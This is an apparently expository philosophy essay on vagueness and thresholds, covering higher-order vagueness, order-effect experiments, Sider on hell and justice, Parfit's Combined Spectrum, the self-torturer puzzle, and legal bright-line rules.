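All four families accept clear cases at both ends. A hermit's hut is not a city, and a settlement of a million people is. Some philosophers deny this. *Vague, so untrue* defends semantic nihilism, on which no sentence containing a vague word is true or false, not even "zero piled stones are a heap". Peter Unger held in 1979 that words like "heap" apply to nothing. These positions avoid the sorites paradox, but anyone who adopts them has to explain why distinguishing huts from cities is so useful.

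The four families also agree that nobody will ever find the last settlement in the row that isn't a city, even with a better census or a more careful study of the dictionary. They disagree about whether there is anything to find. Epistemicists accept that a real difference between a hut and a city requires a sharp line somewhere between them, but they don't accept that anyone must be able to say where the line is before relying on the difference.

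## Whether the borderline zone has edges of its own

Replacing the line between cities and other settlements with a borderline zone produces two lines, each as hard to defend as the original. Someone who gives up looking for the first city in the row might say that a settlement is clearly not a city up to 20,000 inhabitants, that it clearly is one from 60,000, and that nobody can say in between. Historians often describe change this way, for example when they write that a transition began in the 1840s and was over by 1900.

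### The sorites for "clearly"

The backward version of the sorites works just as well with "clearly a city". One person's departure could hardly turn a clear case into a doubtful one, but if it never does, a city of a million that loses all but one of its residents is still clearly a city. On the compromise, the departure that reduces the population from 60,000 to 59,999 does make the difference. But it is no easier to believe that one person can make a settlement *clearly* a city than that one person can make it a city.

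Higher-order vagueness is vagueness about where the borderline cases themselves begin and end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, which lies between day and night but has no obvious first moment. The entry suggests that people overlook this vagueness because they normally assert only what they know, so they pick definite cases when they talk about twilight.

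### More categories, more lines

Another option is to name the zone. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, discusses Michael Dummett's suggestion that we might call anything that is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain an "eminence". Dummett expected that some things would then be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences. Bertrand Russell had earlier considered banning the use of a word in doubtful cases, and thought it would be just as unclear where the ban applied. Similarly, if "town" fills the gap between "village" and "city", one blurred border becomes two, and naming the doubtful cases at both of these borders produces four blurred borders.

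Sainsbury (1990), in *Concepts Without Boundaries*, generalises this. A perfectly precise word has one boundary, which sorts things into two groups. If we replace each boundary with a zone that has two boundaries, and repeat this for n rounds, we get 2ⁿ boundaries and 2ⁿ + 1 groups. Three rounds produce 8 boundaries and 9 groups. The row of settlements from 1 to 1,000,000 inhabitants has only 999,999 places for a boundary, but 20 rounds would require 1,048,576. Delia Graff Fara made the related point, which Wright repeats, that a finite series can't contain borderline cases of every order unless some of them belong to infinitely many orders at once. Wright doubts that belonging to infinitely many orders is intelligible.

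Sainsbury objects that even if there were room for all of these boundaries, one could still sort settlements into those that are beyond doubt cities, those that are beyond doubt not cities, and the rest. This brings back a zone with two sharp edges, but nothing in the way people use the word "city" marks them. His own example is a child growing up, where no single heartbeat ends childhood or even definite childhood.

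He thinks this objection also defeats supervaluationists and degree theorists. In the earlier example with three permissible cut-offs, "this is a city" became true at exactly 50,000 inhabitants. In the example with degrees, "this is not a city" stopped being completely true after the first step. A supervaluationist can reply that it is vague which cut-offs are permissible. Sainsbury answers that the vague word "permissible" then explains the vagueness, rather than the theory's exact machinery. Epistemicists have less trouble because they can treat each edge of the zone as another hidden line.

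### Concepts without boundaries

Sainsbury concludes that vague words classify things without drawing any boundaries. His example is the colour spectrum, which he says has "bands, but no bounds". We can easily tell the colours apart but can't find a place where one stops.

He also denies that borderline cases are enough to make a word vague. He invents a word, "child\*", which is true of people whose hearts have beaten fewer than a million times and false of people whose hearts have beaten more than a million and fifty times. Everyone else is a borderline case. But "child\*" is unlike "child" because its borderline zone has exact edges. Someone who says that settlements with 20,000 to 60,000 people are the borderline cases of "city" is treating "city" like "child\*".

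Sainsbury compares vague words to magnetic poles, which hold some objects firmly and others only loosely. In his view, people learn "red" from clear examples of red and of its rivals, such as yellow, and don't need to learn where red ends. He mentions that people who sort things as "young" or "old" sort them differently if they can also use "middle-aged". The new word attracts cases that the other two held only loosely.

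If there is no boundary anywhere, it may seem to follow that neighbouring settlements must always get the same answer, which is the tolerance premise again. Sainsbury replies that this confuses what the meaning of a word doesn't require with what it forbids. A paint shop can put one tube on the "red" shelf and a barely different one on the "yellow" shelf. Nothing about the word "red" requires the shop to separate these two tubes, but nothing forbids it either. Write R for "the correct use of the word requires that". Sainsbury accepts the first of these claims for every n but not the second, which the sorites needs:

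- ¬R(n and n+1 inhabitants get different answers)
- R(n and n+1 inhabitants get the same answer)

So a clerk who has to list the country's cities may start at 40,213 inhabitants, and a colleague may start at 45,000, without either misusing the word "city".

The difficulty is that one can now ask which is the largest settlement the clerk is *required* to leave off her list. Sainsbury answers that "required" has no boundaries either, but he doesn't justify this, and he admits that the logic of such words remains to be worked out. Although his answer may look like the old regress again, he never promised an exact description at any level, so he has less to explain than someone who did.

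Diana Raffman's theory of permissible stopping places leads to a similar result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks "borderline", like any other vague word, has several permissible ranges of application. So a speaker could start the borderline zone at 20,000 inhabitants or at 22,000 without making a mistake.

### Whether the regress is a mistake

Wright rejects the regress of borderline zones. On what he calls the Buffering view, a zone of borderline cases separates any two vague categories, further zones separate that zone from each category, and so on without end. He argues that this view leads back to the paradox it was supposed to avoid.

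To follow the argument, write D for "definitely" and C(n), as before, for "a settlement of n inhabitants is a city". One might try to say that "city" has no sharp boundary in any of these ways:

1. There is no n such that ¬C(n) and C(n+1).
2. There is no n such that D¬C(n) and DC(n+1).
3. There is no n such that D¬DC(n) and DDC(n+1).

Claim 1 is the sorites premise reworded. Claim 2 seems harmless, because it means only that no definite non-city comes immediately before a definite city, and even one borderline case between them makes that true. But the edge between the borderline cases and the definite cities also seems blurred, so a defender of the Buffering view needs claim 3, and then a similar claim for every further edge.

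Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, suspected that this only postpones the difficulty. The problem arises if "definitely" obeys the natural-looking rule that whatever follows from definite premises is also definite. Suppose that claim 3 is definitely true and that a settlement of n people is definitely not a definite city. If a settlement of n+1 people were a definite city, then by the rule it would be definitely a definite city, which claim 3 excludes. So it is not a definite city, and by the same rule it is definitely not a definite city. The same reasoning applies to n+2 and eventually to a million, so no settlement is definitely a city.

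A defender of higher-order vagueness can reject the rule and say that something may be definitely true without being definitely definitely true. Wright has a further argument against this, in which he calls a statement "absolutely" true if it is definitely true, definitely definitely true, and so on for every finite number of repetitions. Whatever is absolutely true then also seems to be absolutely absolutely true (Wright credits Elia Zardini with this observation), so one can run the same argument with "absolutely" instead of "definitely".

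The defender might respond that even a million people don't *absolutely* make a city in this sense. Wright acknowledges replies of this kind, so his argument isn't a complete refutation. But the reply is hard to accept in his own example of a man whose scalp shows no trace of hair under any microscope. It seems true that this man is definitely bald, however many times one repeats "definitely".

Wright traces the mistake to the idea that borderline cases are a third kind of thing, as purple is a third colour between red and blue. Red and orange would be a better model, because there is no third colour between them. On his account, someone who calls a case borderline is saying that people struggle to form a stable opinion about it. This would explain why naming the zone doesn't help. We can't apply "eminence" consistently because we have no settled idea of what it is supposed to cover.

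He adds that a new word may change the old ones. A child sorting red bricks into one bin and blue bricks into another will probably put some purple bricks in each. If the child gets a third bin for purple, the purple bricks will go there instead. We then have three words with ordinary vagueness, which doesn't show that the first two already had a second level of vagueness.

A finite series of categories can describe a smooth change without implying a jump. Wright gives an example that uses only exact words. As Johnny grows from 5 feet to 6 feet, we can describe him at successive stages as exactly 5 feet tall, 5 feet give or take an inch, exactly 5 feet 1 inch, 5 feet 1 inch give or take an inch, and so on. There is no jump because each description is compatible with the next.

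Some of these descriptions leave something out, and Wright argues that this is unavoidable in any vocabulary if no neighbours are to conflict. Suppose two stages have conflicting descriptions and no conflicting pair is closer together. If no neighbours conflict, at least one stage lies between them. The description of the stage just after the first is compatible with both of the conflicting ones. If the first description is still true of that stage, then the second is false of it, and the stage's own description omits this. If the first description is no longer true of it, something changed between neighbours after all. So a complete description of every stage would reveal a jump, and adding more kinds of borderline case can't prevent this.

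Others defend higher-order vagueness. Raffman sees the fact that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases as evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that people avoid repeating "borderline", as they avoid repeating "know", because the repetition is confusing, not because it is meaningless. It also points out that a pupil hasn't learned "noonish" until he recognises its borderline cases, which suggests that people can be right or wrong about which cases are borderline. Wright could answer that the pupil is learning where other people hesitate.

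The degree theorist Nicholas Smith thinks the so-called problem of higher-order vagueness is a distinct phenomenon that needs its own solution. Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, blames the usual definition of vague words as simply those with borderline cases and no knowable sharp boundaries. He argues that words defined this way would have higher-order vagueness, finds several problems with this implication, and therefore rejects the definition.

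### Dating the start of a transition

None of these views makes it easier to date the start of a transition than its completion. "The settlement began to turn into a city in 1843" is as precise as "it became a city in 1871". An epistemicist would say that there may be such a year but nobody can know it. For Sainsbury, the meaning of "city" doesn't single out a year, and for Wright, the question is partly about when people would start to hesitate. The same applies to an uncertain period that hasn't begun yet, such as one before AI systems could sustain production without people.

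A historian can still give useful dates. Suppose the settlement had 5,000 inhabitants in 1820 and 200,000 in 1900. She can safely say that it was not yet a city in 1820 and was one by 1900. She chose these dates because they lie well outside the borderline zone, so they don't mark its edges. She can narrow the interval by moving the first date to 1830 or 1840, but she becomes less certain as she moves it, and she can't identify the last safe year. If she needs an exact start, she can define one, such as the first year with more than 20,000 inhabitants.

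Sainsbury draws a similar conclusion about the law, which often needs an exact line where the relevant word doesn't supply one. In his example of abortion, there are some ages, measured in minutes, at which the concept of a person neither requires nor forbids us to call a foetus a person. He concludes that nobody can use this concept to establish or overthrow a legal limit at such an age, and that such a limit can be justified only on practical grounds.

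### What speakers do

Experimenters have taken people through sorites series, usually with colours, because a computer can change a colour in very small steps. The main question has been whether the place at which a person changes her answer depends on where she started. To see the two possible effects, imagine that a speaker goes through the settlements in both directions:

| Effect | Going up, she starts saying "city" at | Going down, she stops saying "city" at |
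|---|---|---|
| No effect of direction | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Hysteresis | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| Enhanced contrast | 35,000 | 45,000 |

In hysteresis, a person judging a series of gradually changing cases keeps her first answer for longer than she would have if she had started from the other end of the series. In enhanced contrast, also called negative hysteresis, she gives it up sooner.

Raffman designed and ran an experiment on this with Angela Brown and Delwin Lindsey, two psychologists of colour vision. In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* (2017), she reports that speakers showed both effects. The colours and lighting stayed the same, but changing the order in which people judged the colours made the same person classify the same colour differently. Raffman argues that if colours are what our colour words name, these results count against identifying colours with physical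 properties of surfaces. Her argument depends on a further hypothesis, that vague words need such order effects to apply to continuous change. The results also show that one person can have several switching points, which matters more for the question of where the zone ends.

In two studies reported in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), Paul Égré and colleagues looked for hysteresis, the tendency to persist with the first colour name. Participants classified coloured squares near the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. The researchers mainly found that people tended to switch names early, including in a task that asked them to choose between two colour names. The claim that order matters is therefore well supported, but it would be premature to say that people generally keep to their first answer.

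People may switch early because they judge each colour by contrast with others they have just seen. Hampton, Estes and Simmons found such a contrast effect in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization*. In the first two of their five experiments, people classified one colour of a pair in contrast to the other. The third showed that this happened only when the other colour was relevant to the classification. The fourth indicated that the effect wasn't simply due to the way adjacent colours alter each other's appearance, and in the fifth it also occurred with pictures of everyday things. Because the experiments used pairs, they don't directly explain what happens in a long series.

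Other researchers have asked whether people accept apparent contradictions about borderline cases. Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier published an experiment in 2011 in which 76 people judged statements about five men of different heights. About 45% accepted that the middle one, who was 5 feet 11 inches, was "tall and not tall", and about 54% accepted that he was "neither tall nor not tall". In the same year, David Ripley asked people how strongly they agreed that a circle both was and wasn't near a square. Agreement was highest at intermediate distances.

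These results count against the view that ordinary speakers treat every statement of the form "A and not A" as plainly false, as classical logicians and supervaluationists do. They fit better with a degree theory whose rules make such a statement half true. But they aren't conclusive, because someone who calls a man "tall and not tall" may mean only that he is of medium height, or that he is tall by one standard and not by another.

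Experiments like these can measure how much people agree about each case and how stable one person's answers are. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Raffman's finding that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. She takes this to support the view that nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline.

No such result can show whether there is a hidden boundary. Epistemicists expect people to disagree and change their minds near a line they can't see. They can regard the minority's sharp line as a guess, while Raffman can regard it as a permissible choice. Even perfect agreement wouldn't settle the dispute, since people might all have learned the same convention. Sainsbury adds that psychological data leave out the rules for using a word, such as the rule that anything redder than a red thing *ought* to count as red, whatever people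 call it.

An experimenter also can't find the edges of the borderline zone without first deciding what counts as an edge. Suppose 1,000 people classify the settlements, and he counts a population as borderline if fewer than 95% of them give the same answer. The zone may then run from 22,000 to 58,000. If he had required 99% agreement, the zone would probably have been wider, and the answers don't determine which percentage he should use.

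## Whether a threshold without a sharp line can matter

The inference from "there is no sharp line" to "there is no important difference" is appealing because it starts from a true observation about neighbouring cases. One arrival never seems to turn a settlement into something importantly different. The growth from a hermit's hut to a city is just a long series of single arrivals, so it seems that the hut and the city can't be importantly different either.

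### From single steps to the whole series

Even if each stage of a gradual change is not importantly different from the one before, the last stage can be importantly different from the first, because small differences can add up. If 101 people stand in a row and each is half a centimetre taller than the one before, everyone is within a centimetre of their neighbours' height, but the last person is half a metre taller than the first. "Not importantly different from" also allows small differences, so it doesn't work like "exactly as tall as". If each person in a row is exactly as tall as the next, the first is exactly as tall as the last, however long the row is.

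For anything measurable, they have to. Let V(n) be the value of some quantity after n steps, such as a man's weight after n doughnuts. The total change is the sum of the changes at each step:

V(N) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(N) − V(N−1)]

If the two ends differ, at least some of the steps between them must make a difference, even if it is too small to notice. The dieter's thought that one more chocolate makes no difference is therefore only approximately true. White (2015) is more careful in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, where he writes that a single doughnut would make "practically no difference" to his weight, health or bank account.

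The observation about neighbours does support a weaker conclusion. Settlements of 40,212 and 40,213 people are almost the same in every way that depends on size, unless something gives that one extra person an unusually large effect. Without such an effect, anyone who treats the two settlements very differently needs a reason other than the one-person difference.

### Heaven, hell and near-equals

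In *Hell and Vagueness*, Sider (2002) uses a similar point to argue against the view that everyone ends up definitely in heaven or definitely in hell, everyone in heaven is far better off than everyone in hell, both places have occupants, and God controls the criterion for entry. Sider adds that justice is proportional, meaning it prohibits very unequal treatment of people who are very similar in relevant respects. He argues that no plausible criterion could satisfy this requirement.

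He starts with a God who judges people only by how many obscenities they utter. Suppose that for every total between the lowest and the highest, there is someone with that total. Then there is a number N such that a person with N obscenities goes to hell and a person with N−1 goes to heaven. A just God wouldn't give one swear word that much weight. The result is the same if God counts charitable gifts or combines several virtues in one score.

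A believer might answer that God looks for faith, which a person either has or lacks. Sider replies that faith has borderline cases, such as a drunkard who genuinely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday. God could admit all the borderline cases to heaven, but the line between them and people who definitely lack faith is also vague. In a long enough row of people, each with slightly less faith than the one before, there must still be two neighbours, whom Sider calls Gallant and Goofus, where Gallant goes to heaven and Goofus goes to hell.

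This resembles a sorites, but the sharp line has a different source. In the argument about the city, one can try to avoid the line with a better theory of vagueness. Here, the line comes from the consequence, an afterlife with only two places, so a better theory of the word "faith" wouldn't help Goofus avoid it.

An epistemicist might say that "faith" has a hidden boundary and that God can see it. Sider finds hidden boundaries implausible, and he thinks this one would be useless to a just judge even if it existed. It would be a fact about which states the word "faith" applies to, and the states on either side would still be almost identical. Similarly, Sider would have no more reason to lament losing the last hair before baldness than losing the one before it.

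However, an epistemicist must also accept a hidden boundary for "hair loss worth lamenting". Sider answers that the first lamentable state needn't be *much* more lamentable than the one before it. This seems right, and it applies well beyond hell. Even if every vague word has a sharp boundary, nothing important has to change there.

Dougherty and Poston (2008), in *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice*, reply that there may be a gap in the row. God could arrange the world so that nobody falls close to the line, and hide the gap so that people don't judge one another prematurely. Corabi (2011), in *Eschatological Cutoffs*, objects that God would probably need to know in advance what every free person would do in every situation, and the doctrine that God knows this is controversial even among Christians. He also doubts that a gap would be enough, because if heaven is infinitely better than hell, a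 moderate moral difference between the people on either side wouldn't justify treating them so differently.

In *On Vague Eschatology*, Almeida (2008) rejects the requirement of proportional treatment. He uses supervaluationist semantics to describe two people in nearly the same moral state, only one of whom is beyond redemption, and argues that God may justly send that one to hell and the other to heaven. Corabi suspects that Almeida and Sider are addressing different questions. Sider seems to ask what people deserve for what they have done, while Almeida asks what they can still become. If redemption is possible for one person and impossible for the other, that difference is more relevant than a single obscenity, but it still needs to be explained how two people so alike could have such different prospects.

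Corabi proposes that people go to hell for mortal sins that God has not forgiven. This makes damnation depend on a kind of act instead of a running total, but it will help only if the difference between mortal and lesser sins isn't itself a matter of degree.

Sider also considers the parable of the vineyard, in which a landowner pays the same wage to labourers who worked all day and those who worked one hour. When the first group complains, he says he paid them what they had agreed to and may be generous with his own money. Perhaps God could likewise say that Goofus deserves hell anyway, and that Gallant is lucky. Sider answers that a landowner has limited funds, and that giving some contented people a bonus is different from rescuing some people from agony while leaving others who are just like them.

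Human institutions can often cite limits of this kind to justify a sharp cut-off. Sider mentions college admissions officers, who have incomplete information and a fixed number of places, so their cut-off has to fall somewhere. But such limits don't justify every cut-off. Suppose a finance ministry gives $10 million to each town with at least 50,000 residents. A town of 49,999 gets nothing. If the ministry paid $200 per resident instead, a town of 50,000 would still get $10 million, and the town of 49,999 would get $9,999,800. Sider likewise exempts a continuous afterlife from his argument, because it could treat near-equals nearly equally.

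### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

Some questions, such as whether someone will survive an operation, seem to demand a yes or a no however gradual the underlying change is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this with a series of imaginary operations that he called the Combined Spectrum. At the near end, surgeons leave him as he is. In each later case, they replace slightly more of his cells, making the resulting person slightly less like Parfit and more like the actress Greta Garbo at thirty, in both body and mind. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and make a replica of Garbo from new matter.

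Parfit would clearly survive the smallest operations, and the replica of Garbo would clearly be someone else. Anyone who thinks every case in between has a definite answer must believe in a sharp line, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Parfit found this hard to believe, particularly because nobody could discover where the line was. He concluded that the question "Will that person be me?" is empty in the middle of the series.

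He meant that "yes" and "no" don't describe two different possibilities. Someone who knew which cells the surgeons had replaced, and what the resulting person was like, would already know everything. Parfit compared this to a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. We can ask whether this is the same club or a new one exactly like it, but we don't need the answer to know what happened.

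An epistemicist would say that the question has an answer nobody can know. A believer in indivisible souls would say something similar, but on the grounds that the soul either remains or doesn't. On the soul view, the line would matter because something large would change there, but it would not matter on the epistemicist's view if Sider is right about hidden boundaries.

Parfit thought that we should care about the psychological connections that normally come with survival, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and these can hold to a greater or lesser degree. We could draw a line at 50% of the cells, but he thought that such an arbitrary decision couldn't determine what anyone should hope for or fear. His argument doesn't make the two ends of the series any less different.

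### The self-torturer

Sider's judge and Parfit's surgeons each deal with a case once. In ordinary life the same person often has to choose repeatedly, and each choice moves him one step along the series. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) made this problem famous. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may stay where he is or advance by one setting, and he gets $10,000 for every advance. He may never go back, although each week he has a period to try out other settings and compare them.

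Every week he seems to have the same good reason to advance, since he will be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. If he advances every time, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly return the money to go back to 0. White adds that the pain needn't be extreme at any moment for him to want this, because it will last for the rest of his life.

The man prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on to setting 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences run in a circle, so they are intransitive. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow this, since it gives each outcome a single value, and values can't go up at every step and end lower than they began. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position, because we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

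Defenders of the standard theory reply that at least one of the man's preferences is mistaken. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest letting him try the settings many times in varying order and describe each one. At one setting he might say "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and at the next setting 96% and 4%. Such differences must exist somewhere, since he describes the first and last settings so differently. He should treat them as evidence that the pain has increased, even if he can't feel it increase when he compares two settings directly.

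A made-up formula shows how the decision would then work. Suppose that every $10,000 is worth the same to him, and that the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing n² × $20. His net gain is then:

n × $10,000 − n² × $20

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 240 | $2,400,000 | $1,152,000 | $1,248,000 |
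| 250 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 260 | $2,600,000 | $1,352,000 | $1,248,000 |
| 500 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $20,000,000 | −$10,000,000 |

The best setting is 250, and the step to 251 is the first that isn't worth taking. That step costs him only $20 on balance, so it isn't surprising that nothing about it stands out. Stopping ten settings too early or too late costs him $2,000, while going all the way to the end leaves him $10 million worse off than he was at the start. He therefore doesn't need to find the exact threshold, but he does need to stop near it.

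### Vague projects

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman reject this solution. They object that the man may care only about how he feels now, not about how often he would use certain words on other occasions. They also think the standard theory gives the wrong advice about one-time choices.

Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse, and he knows that they won't repeat the offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he may certainly accept. But on the standard theory, if this increase in pain isn't worth the money to someone in a long series of choices, it isn't worth the money to Barry either. In the made-up example, a man whose pain was already at the level of setting 400 should refuse $10,000 for one more step, since the added pain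 would be as bad for him as losing $16,020. Whether this is absurd depends on whether an increase he can't feel could be that bad for him.

Tenenbaum and Raffman want to explain why it is fine to take the money once but irrational to take it a thousand times. They begin with what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. An author has to spend many hours at her desk, but no particular minute is necessary. She can read one more newspaper article before going back to work and still finish the book, but she won't finish it if she always reads one more.

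This is different from having several equally good opportunities. A man who wants milk passes seven shops on his way home. He can skip any of the first six, but if he skips them all, he must stop at the seventh. The author has no such last opportunity, because there is no minute at which she must start typing or fail.

On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, a vague project requires an agent to do enough to complete it. It also gives her many permissions, each allowing her to work on the project at a given moment even when something else would be better if she considered only that moment. If she never uses these permissions, she is irrational, although none of her choices was irrational by itself. They call this "top-down" irrationality.

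The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living relatively free of pain. He may refuse the money at many settings, and he must refuse it at one of them before it is too late. Barry's single choice isn't part of a series that threatens his project, so he has no such permission to refuse. The theory also fits the case of a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets each week that he has accepted the offer before and has no reason to expect another. He ends up in the same agony, but he doesn't seem irrational, because he never saw his choices as a series.

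Critics doubt that the projects are vague in the required sense. *Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)* argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded: we want less pain rather than more, and don't aim for a vaguely defined level that is good enough. If so, the self-torturer can weigh each increase in pain against the money, and he has no vague standard to fall short of.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, agrees that the desire for less pain is comparative, but he thinks the puzzle is a sorites anyway. His example is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. In a precise version, a cairn needs exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and the shepherd has ten hours. He can watch television for two and a half hours, but if he waits another half-hour he will be one stone short.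 In the ordinary version, it is vague how many stones make a cairn, so it is also vague when he must start, but it doesn't follow that he can always wait a little longer.

According to Elson, the self-torturer makes a similar mistake about the comparison "this extra pain is worth $10,000". The comparison is true at low settings and false at high ones, and the point where it stops being true is vague or unknowable. If Elson is right, the claim that the self-torturer *always* has good reason to advance is another tolerance premise, and the standard theory can reject it.

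Elson's explanation seems better suited to pain and money, which people can trade off by degrees. Tenenbaum and Raffman's fits the book better, because half a book may be worth nothing to its author. But on both accounts, "I may always take one more step" does not follow from "one more step is harmless".

### Choosing where to stop

Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose a stopping point before he starts and keep to it. White quotes Quinn's view that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the facts. If the man planned to stop at 250 and has learned nothing new by the time he gets there, the temptation of another $10,000 is no reason to change his mind, because he knew about it when he made the plan.

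The philosopher Michael Bratman bases a similar rule on regret. If the man abandons his plan at 250, he will face the same temptation at 251, and he has little reason to think he will resist it there. He can therefore expect to continue to 1,000 and to regret abandoning the plan. Duncan MacIntosh has suggested picking a number at random from a range that is safe, even if its edges are vague.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person has no reason to expect the slide. Suppose a woman plans to stop at 25 but changes her mind when she gets there and stops at 26. She has more money and no more pain than she was willing to accept, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. Similarly, people who browse the internet before writing an important memo usually stop in time without having chosen the exact second in advance.

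White finds a different problem. If the man never makes a plan and goes all the way to 1,000, he has clearly gone wrong, even though he hasn't broken a plan. Criticising him for failing to plan doesn't capture how badly he went wrong, because he would have deserved the same criticism if he had happened to stop at a sensible setting, which would have been a much smaller mistake. White therefore proposes to judge the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt from the start, whether or not he adopted one.

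MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, also defends the man who keeps going, arguing that it isn't irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose according to them. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man also has an opinion about the series as a whole. If he could choose any setting in a single decision, he would never choose the last one.

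These objections count against plans as an explanation of what makes the self-torturer irrational, but less so against plans as advice. A person who has often failed to stop "in a minute" has evidence that she will fail again, and she can protect herself by choosing a number to stop at. The number needn't be special, but she shouldn't reopen the question merely because the next number is almost the same.

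### Lines that the law draws

A legislature that sets a voting age or a speed limit chooses a stopping point in advance for everybody. Lawyers call this kind of exact rule a bright-line rule and contrast it with a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A driver at 31 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 29, and nobody becomes mature overnight. But with an exact limit, people can know beforehand what the law requires, and officials have less room to favour their friends. Checking a date of birth is also much easier than assessing the maturity of every voter.

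Serious consequences can depend on such a line. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the United States Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. The court conceded that the qualities that distinguish young people from adults don't disappear when someone turns 18. A murderer may therefore escape execution because he acted the day before his eighteenth birthday rather than the day after, which is uncomfortably close to the case of Goofus and Gallant. An important difference is that a murderer over 18 doesn't automatically receive a death sentence. Jurors can still treat his youth as a reason for mercy, so the law combines a sharp line with a judgement of degree.

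The usual objection to such lines is that they are arbitrary. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes answered it in his 1928 dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman*. He accepted that a line between childhood and maturity looks arbitrary by itself and might almost as well be a little to one side. But he thought that when there has to be a line and logic cannot fix it exactly, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

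This is a good defence of 18 against 18 years and one week, but defending 18 against 16 or 21 would require evidence about what people of those ages are like. The argument also assumes there has to be a line. A vote is hard to divide, but a speeding fine can rise with the speed, so that a driver just over the limit pays little more than one just under it.

Some legal philosophers think that lawmakers should often leave a threshold vague. Timothy Endicott argues in *The Value of Vagueness* (2011) that precision can itself make a law arbitrary. For example, a legislature could replace the word "neglect" in a law against child neglect with a table stating how long a parent may leave a child of each age alone. The table would punish some harmless absences and permit some dangerous ones, because a child's safety depends on the child and the place as well as on age and time.

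Jeremy Waldron, in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011), answers the complaint that a vague law can't guide anyone. A law that tells drivers to go no faster than is reasonable guides them by requiring them to consider the weather, the traffic and the road when deciding how fast to drive. A numerical speed limit would relieve them of some of this thinking, but a driver who relies on the limit alone may go too fast in fog.

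A vague standard can also guide people who know they are in the borderline zone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that anyone who concedes that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" concedes that he doesn't know it is seaworthy. An owner who has a duty to sail only when he knows the ferry is seaworthy should therefore keep it in port.

Standards are harder to enforce fairly. In the late 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its rural highways and required only a speed that was "reasonable and proper". A police officer who stopped Rudy Stanko at 85 miles per hour thought this was too fast for the road, but offered no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable. In 1998 the state's supreme court held that the requirement was unconstitutionally vague, and the legislature introduced a numerical limit the following year. A driver can use a vague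 standard to decide how carefully to drive, but it is a less satisfactory basis for punishing someone who decided slightly differently.

Exact lines create a problem of their own, because people adjust their behaviour to them. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and to share profits. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Economists call such a cluster beside a cut-off "bunching". *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, a 2016 study by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used French data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the laws cost firms above the line the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu have argued that many firms under-report their size to stay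 below the threshold, so some of the bunching may not reflect the firms' real sizes.

The jump in these figures is real, but the French legislature created it by setting a cut-off, and a different cut-off would probably have moved it. A researcher who knew nothing about French law might conclude instead that firms naturally find it hard to grow past 49 people.

### Three ways to matter

A threshold can matter by degree, by a change of kind, or because a rule attaches a consequence to it. All three could apply to the self-torturer. His pain matters by degree, since each setting is slightly worse for him than the last, and 600 is much worse than 200. Somewhere between those two settings, he may also lose the ability to sleep through the night or hold down a job. That loss is a change of kind, even if the bad nights become more frequent so gradually that he can't date it. And if an insurer pays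 a disability pension to anyone at setting 400 or above, the step from 399 to 400 makes a large difference to his income, although he can't feel the difference in pain.

The exact number matters only under the insurer's rule, and one can find it by reading the policy. To find the setting at which he stops sleeping, one would have to observe him over many weeks, and the answer would be a range. If only the degree of pain matters, there may be no threshold to look for, and the useful question is how much worse one setting is than another.

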